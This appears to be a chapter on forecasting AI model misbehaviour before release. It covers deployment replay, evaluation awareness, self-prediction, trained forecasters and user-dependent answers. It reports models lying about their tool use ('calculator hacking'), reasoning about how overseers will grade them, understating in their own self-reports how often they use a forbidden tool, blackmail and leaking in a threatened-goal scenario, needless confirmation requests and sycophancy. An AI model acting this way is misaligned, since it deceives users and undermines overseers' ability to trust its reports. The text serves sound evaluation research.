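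Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error factor as 1.5. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any method that captures which ones are common will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast. The median error factor is about 1.5 for both.

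The differences show up in particular behaviours. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error factor of forecast | Error factor of previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
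| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Before they saw the results, Williams and colleagues had registered the claim that the simulation would beat the previous-rate baseline. They tested this with a score that measures how improbable the real count would be if the forecast $p$ were correct:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

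The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, so the trial did not support the claim. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66 per cent of the time.

Fabricated facts had the largest effect on that average, because the score gives more weight to common behaviours. The team at first miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for this behaviour as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look much worse than it was. The simulation's advantage was too small to rule out chance even with that mistake in its favour.

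The simulation did better than the Challenging Prompts on six of the nine behaviours where both gave a forecast. The difference in average score was barely statistically significant. However, the researchers corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirming their second registered claim.

They argue that the simulation is most useful when rates change, which the previous-rate baseline can't predict because it assumes they stay the same. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the real rate than the baseline was. But before a release, a developer sees only the forecast change. The simulation forecast a change of about twofold or more from GPT-5.2's real rate for six behaviours, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction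 for four of them. For the other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the simulation forecast a large fall but the real rate rose.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this to the user as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before users encountered it. The replayed conversations didn't need to contain calculator hacking, because GPT-5.1 wrote the new replies.

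The team knew of only one new kind of misconduct in the whole period, and it was fairly common, so the result is limited evidence of how well an audit would find others. After the release of GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misconduct. They calculate that any new kind occurring in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times in the sample. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times.

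Calculator hacking was hard to forecast even though it was already known. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it had become three times as common.

### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people have begun to write different things to the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The forecast divided by the real rate is then a product of two ratios:

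$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares old conversations with new ones in the same simulated environment. The second compares the simulated environment with the real one for the same model and the same kind of conversation.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real rate is 30, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 15, and replaying GPT-5.2's conversations gives 20. The environment lowers the estimate by a factor of 2 and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.33, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

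Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error factor would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the real product's, which they say they have since fixed. If so, later forecasts should be better, but only another release can confirm that.

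The change in conversations mattered less than the researchers expected, at least between models released a few months apart. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. This drift may be partly due to OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

### Whether the model notices the replay

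Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour as real use or a test, to find out whether replay avoids evaluation awareness. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9 and 100 per cent for the traditional tests. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it was often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with a school assignment. It recognised the traditional tests largely by obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

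They also looked for metagaming, or reasoning about who is overseeing the model or how they will grade it. It occurred in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 per cent of samples from alignment tests. Explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test occurred in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of the test samples. On every measure, the rate in the replay was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

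In this comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own past conversations. In a real forecast the candidate continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the change of writer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested this by having models rewrite between one and nine of the last messages in a conversation, then judge how test-like it looked. The original writer affected the ratings however many messages the models replaced, and accounted for 8 to 11 per cent of the variation. The study compared models from different companies, though, so the traces may be fainter between successive models from the same company.

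### Replaying work with tools

A chat reply often depends only on the conversation, but a coding assistant also reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. The files it read and the websites it contacted may have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model work on the live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model as a simulator to make up the result of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding assistant. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. If the new model ran the same command as the old one, for example, the simulator could return the same output,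 including any error message.

To check the realism, the researchers showed a judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time without these aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of them, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, so a stronger judge might have detected more. Even convincing simulated sessions could give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so comparing rates is the more relevant check. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave rates similar to those in the real sessions. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they compared rates with real sessions only for GPT-5.4.

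### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to publication in return for free use of the models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Using the public chats, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

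Sheahan and Carroll's companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), added two older models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates on WildChat and those in real use. For 95 per cent of the forecasts, the predicted rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on the old chats at close to its real rate.

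Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either, and a grader may need it to tell a lie from a mistake. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error factor for the dishonest behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The public chats were much less useful for predicting misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that error factors for six such behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the chats in their sample had at most two user messages and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

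Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up, so the agreement may not mean that everyday chats can reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. They also note that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.

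### Out of reach of replay

OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities, as described in the previous section, is one way to estimate rarer failures, but it too assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones.

Past conversations contain only what people thought to ask older models. If a new model can manage someone's bank account and older models couldn't, replaying last month's chats won't show what it does with the money, no matter how many are sampled.

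Replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would have reacted. Someone whose request the old model refused may push further if the new one partly complies, and over a few weeks people learn what a model will do and tell others. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but the forecasts did not meaningfully improve. That result is weak evidence about slower changes in how people use a model.

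OpenAI removes names and other identifying details before replaying a conversation. This protects users, but a replay therefore can't reveal behaviour that depends on the model recognising a particular person.

Long agent runs are even harder to rehearse, because each action changes the situation for the next one and a session can drift far from the recorded one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

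Some failures will therefore become apparent only in use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model can find them sooner by searching real conversations for user responses that suggest the assistant has done something wrong.

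## Asking the model, or training a second one, to predict behaviour

Replaying past conversations can't show how a model will respond to requests that nobody has made yet. A developer could ask the model what it would do, which takes almost no effort and works for any situation someone can describe. But the answer may reflect what the model has learned about AI systems in general rather than how it behaves. The developer could also train a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from a record of what it has done.

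### Models that describe their own training

Finetuned models can sometimes describe a tendency that nobody has described to them. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, finetuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions such as whether to take a guaranteed $50 or a 50 per cent chance of $100. The training answer was always the riskier option, but the examples avoided the word "risk" and similar terms. When the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold" 54 per cent of the time, and most of its other answers were "aggressive" or "reckless". A copy trained on the opposite choices always answered "cautious".

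Betley and colleagues call this behavioural self-awareness, meaning that a model can accurately describe how it tends to act without seeing examples of its behaviour in the prompt. They also found it for a more complicated goal, after finetuning GPT-4o on conversations in which the assistant steers the user towards saying a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. The model could describe this goal, although no training example had stated it.

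In these experiments, the researchers gave the model one strong tendency and then asked about it. Forecasting an ordinary model's behaviour is harder, because a developer needs to know how often it will do something and in which situations. Even when a model describes itself correctly, it may describe other people the same way. When the researchers asked the risk-seeking model about a user's friend Lucy, it tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, though less strongly than itself. Adding training questions about other people, with the answers the original GPT-4o would give, almost removed this effect, even for people not mentioned in those questions.

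The researchers also trained models to behave differently when a particular trigger was present. These models could sometimes report that they had such a behaviour, but they could not give an example of the trigger. A forecaster would need to know the trigger to predict when the behaviour will occur.

### Separating self-knowledge from knowledge of AI

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked nine models from six companies to predict their own behaviour, and ran three of them both with and without reasoning. The nine evaluations covered behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. In one, the model answers a question correctly, the user insists that another answer is right, and the researchers measure how often the model gives up its correct answer in each academic subject. A forecast predicts this rate for every subject, and its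 score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Predicting the same rate for every subject scores zero.

The researchers tried several ways to get a forecast from the model. In the simplest, they described a situation and asked the model how many times out of 100 it would take a certain action. In a paired comparison, they described two situations and asked which one it would be more likely to take the action in, so it didn't have to state a rate. They also showed it the exact test questions, one at a time, and asked it to predict its own result on each. Finally, they had another model write 25 scenarios from a description. The model under test acted out each scenario twice, and a grader counted how often it took the action.

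To check whether the answers reflected self-knowledge, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has self-knowledge, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general. They also tried predicting each model's behaviour from the other models' answers about themselves. The table gives the average correlations.

| What the model receives | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
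|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Two situations to compare | 0.22 | not tested | not tested |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Scenarios to act out | 0.14 | not applicable | not applicable |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The other models' answers did better still, perhaps partly because averaging several answers reduces noise. With the exact questions, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. In a separate test, Blandfort and Pawar asked six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, to predict Llama's accuracy in different subjects, and the other five all did better than Llama.

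If all models behaved alike, general knowledge of AI would be enough and self-knowledge would add nothing. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, about 56 per cent of the measurable variation is specific to the model. This model-specific share was only about 4 per cent for accuracy in different subjects, so self-knowledge could hardly have helped the model predict its accuracy. The share was about 97 per cent in a test where customers press an airline's assistant to break company policy, yet the model's predictions of its own behaviour scored only 0.11, even when it was given the exact test material.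 That test had only seven conditions, and the model saw only the start of each long conversation, so the low score may partly reflect how hard such conversations are to forecast.

Self-predictions contained a little information that the other models' average behaviour did not. After accounting for that average, predictions made from the exact questions had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour. This could reflect slight self-knowledge, but a model could also achieve this correlation by reading the questions carefully. The largest models' plain self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

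Asking models about themselves also made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they were given the exact questions. In a test of whether models under pressure would use a forbidden tool, every model denied in every condition that it would, understating the real rate by an average of 42 points. Explaining the test more fully could make the denials stronger. One Gemini model first predicted that it would choose a wrong answer for extra points 75 per cent of the time, but predicted zero once the question described the behaviour explicitly.

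Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general because this removes much of the flattering bias. The predicted rates were still no more accurate, because they were too high for some behaviours and too low for others. With only a description of the situation, predictions about AI in general were off by an average of 27 points, compared with 25 for predictions about the model itself. The general question is therefore more useful for ranking situations by risk than for estimating how often a failure will happen.

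Acting out scenarios worked much better in one evaluation, where an AI agent could resort to blackmail or leak information when someone threatened its goals. The correlation was 0.56, but it fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer saw the exact test material. Those scenarios copied the format of the originals but often left out the pressure that led models to misbehave.

### Training a model to explain itself

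A model that describes its own behaviour in ordinary conversation usually gets no feedback on whether the description is true. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provided this feedback in *Introspective Coupling* by training models on explanations checked against the models' behaviour.

In the main experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They ran each question with and without the hint and recorded both answers. They then asked the model how its answer would change if the hint were removed, and trained it to give the recorded result. For example, if it had answered A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that its answer would change to B.

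Explanation training can also change how a model answers ordinary questions, which would make the recorded explanations out of date. The researchers therefore added a penalty for such changes. For an explanation $e$, a question about the hint $q$, and an ordinary question $x$ with answer $y$, the training loss is the average of

$$-\log p(e\mid q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\big)$$

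Here $p_0$ is the original model, $p$ is the model in training, KL measures how much their answer probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Before this training, the model gave the correct explanation only 14 to 18 per cent of the time across three tasks, even with examples in the prompt. The training changed its answers somewhat despite the penalty. Afterwards, on the task with hints, its explanations matched its new behaviour about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent for the old behaviour it had learned to describe. When the two conflicted, it described the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

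They then tested whether a model's explanations would reflect behaviour it had learned in separate training. They trained the model to give particular answers to invented nonsense science questions, but to explain its answers only on ordinary questions. When asked how removing a hint would change its answers to the nonsense questions, it was right 90.5 per cent of the time. A model with the same explanation training but no training on the nonsense questions predicted these answers only at chance, so the explanations depended on the newly learned behaviour.

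The model was also right 79.8 per cent of the time on new nonsense questions, for which it had learned neither answers nor explanations. To be marked correct, it had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer and name the answer it would give without the hint. Always saying yes to the first part would be right about three-quarters of the time, because the model usually followed the hint, which was chosen at random from four options. The second part was harder to guess, because the answers without the hint were spread almost evenly across the four options.

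This training provided thousands of examples of what the model actually did when the input changed, which plain questioning does not. It also seems to have connected the model's explanations to the computation that produces its answers. When the researchers altered activations in ways that affected the model's answer, its explanation tended to shift in the same direction. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.20 in the original model.

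The examples can come from a different model. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on a Llama model's explanations, which matched Qwen's own on only 53 per cent of questions, and Qwen still explained its current behaviour correctly 69 per cent of the time. But the examples must include both changed and unchanged answers. If a model refuses almost every harmful request, whoever the user claims to be, it can learn to output "my answer would not change" without learning anything about its own behaviour.

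These results are compatible with the poor self-predictions in *Strangers to Themselves*. To explain the effect of a hint, a model only needs to work out how it would answer one question without the hint. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that it's harder for a model to report how often it behaves in a certain way across many situations, because no single computation contains that rate. When they finetuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned some narrow self-predictions, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of task, so it's unclear whether their method would produce accurate explanations more generally.

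### Training a separate forecaster

Using a second model as the predictor avoids any bias a model has towards describing itself favourably. Blandfort and Pawar gave Claude Sonnet 4 a record of how often another model had shown a behaviour in some conditions and asked it to predict the rates in others. Its predictions correlated at 0.28 with the measured rates, compared with 0.19 when the tested model made predictions from its own record.

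In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained predictors specifically to forecast a model's behaviour. Their forecaster reads the text of one run by a reasoning model, including the prompt, the chain of thought and the final answer. It outputs a number, whereas an activation decoder answers questions about another model's activations in words.

One forecaster predicts whether the model would give the same answer if it ran again. To calculate the true value, the researchers run the model on the same prompt ten times. If $c$ of $n$ usable runs give a particular answer, the score for each of those runs is

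$$\frac{c-1}{n-1}$$

If eight out of ten runs agree, each of the eight scores 7/9, or 0.78, because seven of the other nine runs gave the same answer.

Another forecaster predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt, such as one piece of evidence. The researchers remove that part and run the model ten more times. If the original answer appears in a fraction $c_{\text{orig}}$ of runs with the full prompt and $c_{-s}$ without part $s$, the effect of removing it is

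$$\frac{c_{\text{orig}}-c_{-s}}{c_{\text{orig}}}$$

with negative values set to zero. If the answer appears in nine out of ten runs with the full prompt and three out of ten without the part, the effect is 0.67.

Producing these labels took an average of roughly 590 runs per test prompt, because each prompt had 58 scored parts on average. Once trained, the forecaster needs only one existing run and a single pass through its network. To build it, Levy and colleagues copied the model they wanted to predict, added a new output component and trained the whole copy on the labels.

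Their main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, which they tested on maths problems, logic puzzles and claims to check against Wikipedia. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to read the same runs and make the same forecasts. The scores below are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

| Forecaster | Effect of removing part of the prompt | Agreement between reruns |
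|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| OLMo asked about its own run | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The trained forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power. Its advantage was small for edits to the prompt but large for reruns. OLMo's own forecasts were much worse, even though the researchers asked for them right after it answered, in the same conversation.

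Levy and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought contains information about future behaviour that an ordinary reader misses. Their results support this mainly for reruns, where removing the chain of thought cut the forecaster's score from 0.57 to 0.32. For edits, the score fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the prompt and answer contained nearly all the information the forecaster used.

### Forecasts on new material

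The forecaster can handle new material that is similar enough to its training data. After training on other kinds of Wikipedia claims, it scored 0.57 on the effects of edits to numerical claims, while the better of the two large models scored 0.46. On reruns it scored 0.31, compared with 0.22.

It did much worse when the researchers trained it on two of the three datasets and tested it on the third. Its scores for edits ranged from 0.37 to 0.65, below those of both large models on every dataset. For reruns on logic puzzles, it scored 0.005, no better than guessing.

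Further training on the new dataset raised the scores for edits to between 0.64 and 0.85, slightly above those of the large models. The scores for reruns also improved, but only to 0.19 on the mathematical problems. This training requires labelled runs from the new dataset, so the forecaster can't replace testing the model on a new kind of task.

The method also needs the target model's weights and chain of thought, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models. Levy and colleagues tested it only on OLMo and a smaller Qwen model. They predicted changes in answers rather than harmful answers, but suggest the approach could work for any behaviour that a program can label.

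### Choosing a method and checking a self-report

If a developer can run the model in the situation of interest, measuring its behaviour is better than asking the model to predict it. A trained forecaster is useful when the model will handle a very large number of similar queries. A company could use one to find answers that would probably change on a rerun and send them to a person for review, without paying for the reruns.

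When a situation is too expensive or dangerous to test, results from similar models may be more informative than the model's self-reports. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the average measured behaviour of the other models correlated with the target model's behaviour at 0.53, a higher correlation than any method of asking the target produced. But this average failed on the airline test, where models differed most, with a correlation of −0.09. If no such measurements exist, a developer can ask the model to compare situations, or ask it about AI agents in general, and use the answers to decide what to test first.

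A self-report should count as evidence about a particular model only if it predicts that model's behaviour better than general knowledge of AI does. Suppose a model predicts that it will refuse 30 per cent of teenagers' medical questions but only 5 per cent of doctors'. The developer should record this prediction before testing and compare it with the model's predictions about AI in general and other models' predictions about themselves. If the numbers are all similar, the self-report reveals little about this model. The developer should also ask while posing as different users, because a model's stated confidence can shift with the user's identity.

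A stronger check is to change the model's behaviour and see whether its report changes too. The developer could finetune the model to treat the two groups alike, without telling it, and ask again. If the model now predicts equal refusal rates and tests confirm the prediction, its reports on this subject deserve some trust. Its reports on other subjects would still need checking, because Guo and colleagues demonstrated accurate explanations only on the kind of task they had trained each model to explain.

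Without such checks, a model's denial is especially weak evidence. In the forbidden-tool test, every model denied that it would use the tool, including those that often did, so the denials could not help a developer tell which models were safe.

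## Testing whether answers change with the inferred user

A model's predictions of its own behaviour, its medical advice and its judgement of a quarrel can all change depending on who is asking. To measure this, a developer sends the same request many times and changes only the clues about who sent it.

### Why a model forms a picture of its user

Pre-training gives a model practice in guessing who wrote a text, and in a chat the user writes much of the text. Post-training adds an incentive to act on the guess. Suppose someone asks whether they were wrong to miss a sister's wedding, and the model can answer frankly or reassuringly. In this example, with invented numbers, half the raters want a frank opinion, and 80 per cent of them approve of the frank answer and 50 per cent of the reassuring one. The other half want comfort, and 40 per cent of them approve of the frank answer and 90 per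 cent of the reassuring one. A model that can't distinguish the two groups gets 60 per cent approval for frankness and 70 per cent for reassurance, so training pushes it towards reassuring everyone. If it can distinguish them, it gets 85 per cent by giving each group what it wants.

Rewarding a model for users' approval can teach it to flatter users in general or more selectively. Researchers have found that models trained on users' feedback may learn to identify people who are easier to manipulate and behave differently with them. But developers can train a model to treat people alike, so it may guess a user's income correctly and still give everyone the same advice.

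### How much the text gives away

An experiment in 2024 showed that GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, could infer several traits of an author from a short text. Researchers gave it an average of 300 words from essays written for the dating site OKCupid in 2012, then asked about the author. It got the author's gender right 86 per cent of the time. It also did much better on education and ethnicity than a baseline that always gives each group's share of the population, but it did no better than the baseline on sexual orientation or on whether the author was over 30. Because the essays might have been in the training data, the researchers also tested the model on a newer collection, where it got gender right 80 per cent of the time.

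Recent models can sometimes identify a writer from a sample of their text. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) describes how Claude Opus recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from a short piece of unpublished work. A friend got the same result on another computer, so the model was probably not using her account details. It also identified her from a film review, a student's progress report and some fiction. Piper has published a great deal, so the model may not recognise people who have published less. The results are also inconsistent. In the discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one attempt produced twenty guesses without naming a text's author, while Claude Opus 4.7 identified the author from the same prompt.

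### The matched-clue test

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, built 14.8 million prompts by adding clues about race and gender to questions about health, pay and the law. In one question, somebody who has had unexplained weight loss for two days asks whether to see a doctor. The researchers signalled that this person was Black in four ways:

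| Type of clue | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Name | A stored note gives the user's name as Tyrone |
| Dialect | The question begins "I done had unexplained weight loss" |
| Earlier conversation | The question follows a chat about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power |
| Explicit statement | A stored note describes the user as a Black male |

They chose questions whose correct answer does not depend on race or gender, so any consistent difference between groups counted as bias.

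To find out whether a model treats one user unusually, a developer compares that user's results with those of ordinary users on the same requests. If $y_{i,u}$ is the outcome on request $i$ when the clues point to user $u$, and $\bar y_i$ is the average outcome for ordinary users on that request, the shift for user $u$ is

$$\Delta_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_{i,u}-\bar y_i\big)$$

The outcome could be a recommended salary, a grade, or 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Because the developer compares answers to the same request, it doesn't matter that some requests are harder than others.

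Ordinary users also differ from one another, partly because the model samples its words at random. The developer therefore divides the shift by the standard deviation $s$ of the ordinary users' shifts:

$$z_u = \frac{\Delta_u}{s}, \qquad s^2 \approx \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2/n$ is the sampling noise, which falls as the developer adds or repeats requests, and $\tau$ is the lasting variation in how the model treats ordinary people. Neither is likely to explain a shift much larger than $s$.

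A prompt with no clue about the user's identity is a poor substitute for a prompt from an ordinary user. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave models stories from an internet forum and asked whether the narrator was at fault. Adding any clue about the narrator's identity cut agreement with the forum's verdict by up to seven percentage points. If a developer had compared prompts from women with prompts that had no clue, this drop would have looked like an effect of gender. A model may also assume an identity when the prompt gives no clue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked three models to guess the race of users who had given no clue, two nearly always guessed White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered that it was unknown.

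The developer should also include irrelevant clues. *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs* (D'Avenia and Basile, 2025) tested how unrelated information in a prompt affects the opinions models express. If a note about the user's favourite colour changes an answer as much as a note about their age, the change probably has little to do with age.

### When a different answer is a worse one

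Some differences between answers are desirable. An eight-year-old who asks about gravity needs a simpler explanation than a physics postgraduate does. But adapting an answer helps only when the model correctly guesses what the user needs, and models do this imperfectly. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared a model's first, fifth and tenth most likely descriptions of the person behind a message. They preferred the first a little over 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. All three were usually plausible, so this was a hard test.

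Some people also get less accurate answers. Weeber and colleagues asked models to judge whether medical claims were true. With some clues, accuracy was more than five percentage points lower for non-binary users than for men, although a claim is equally true whoever asks about it. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Who's Asking?* that what users reveal about themselves can change the accuracy of factual answers, and can also lead a model to refuse or to claim limitations it doesn't have.

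Stereotyping means judging a person by a belief about their group when information about that person should be used instead. Weeber and colleagues found that when users stated their age, the models they tested recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people. The researchers suggest that the models treated age as a sign of experience. But the salary questions came from a collection that gives each applicant's education and work history, so the models did not need to infer experience from age.

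### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model gives users the answers they seem to want, at the expense of accuracy or candour. Cheng and colleagues argue that this often happens because the model mistakes a user who wants information for one who wants reassurance.

The researchers asked models to describe the people behind several kinds of message, including forum posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation" for personal questions, while the most common phrases for everyday chatbot requests were mostly about creative writing. The researchers also had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user wants emotional support. Scores for wanting support correlated with emotional validation in the answer (0.62), and scores for the user being right correlated with acceptance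 of doubtful premises (0.47).

Asking for these scores could make the model's next answer more sycophantic, changing the behaviour the scores are meant to explain. A developer can avoid this by collecting the answer and the scores in separate sessions.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models form this mistaken picture because they learn from conversations between people, but people want different things from a machine than from each other. For one set of questions, participants said the asker wanted reassurance or sympathy 94 per cent of the time when the question was for another person. When they imagined asking an AI system the question themselves, they expected such support 58 per cent of the time. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since participants judged what somebody else wanted in the first case and what they themselves would expect in the second.

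Long conversations may make the problem worse. The researchers had models score eight real conversations, each with more than 500 turns, from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm during delusional exchanges with a chatbot. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for assumptions linked to sycophancy rose as the conversations went on, while Llama's fell, perhaps because it handles long texts less well. Eight conversations are too few to establish a general trend, but the results are a reason to run matched-clue tests late in a conversation as well as at the start.

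Even the way a user phrases a claim can change a model's answer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models agree more with users who seem more committed to their position. Someone who writes "I believe X is true" may get less criticism than someone who asks whether X is true. Telling the model to rephrase the user's message as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. A forecast based on neutrally worded test questions will therefore tend to underestimate how often a model agrees with users who are confident but wrong.

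### When the model recognises the user

In a 2026 study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested what happens when the clues point to a particular person. They use the term "user awareness" for a model recognising from the context who the user is and acting on it. Such clues are common. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, includes the email address of the user's account in the text the model receives, and a model with access to files may find the user's name in them.

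The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70. The first group contained well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers. The second contained an invented "twin" for each of them, with the same employer and an ordinary name. The third contained celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes, and the fourth contained invented members of the American public, who served as the baseline. In the main experiment, Claude received an email address and a short note with the user's name and profession or employer.

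Every identity then sent the same requests, about 100 for each task:

- Claude read a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who is not on the approved list. It chose an action and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way.
- It estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question without trying to solve it.
- It graded an assistant's answer from 1 to 10.
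- It responded to a request that might or might not be harmful, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes.

The average differences were small. With well-known AI people, Claude's confidence in its chosen action was 1.4 percentage points lower than with the general public, its estimated chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. In 4 per cent more of the trials, it also reasoned before stating its confidence. With so many trials, these differences were still very unlikely to be due to chance.

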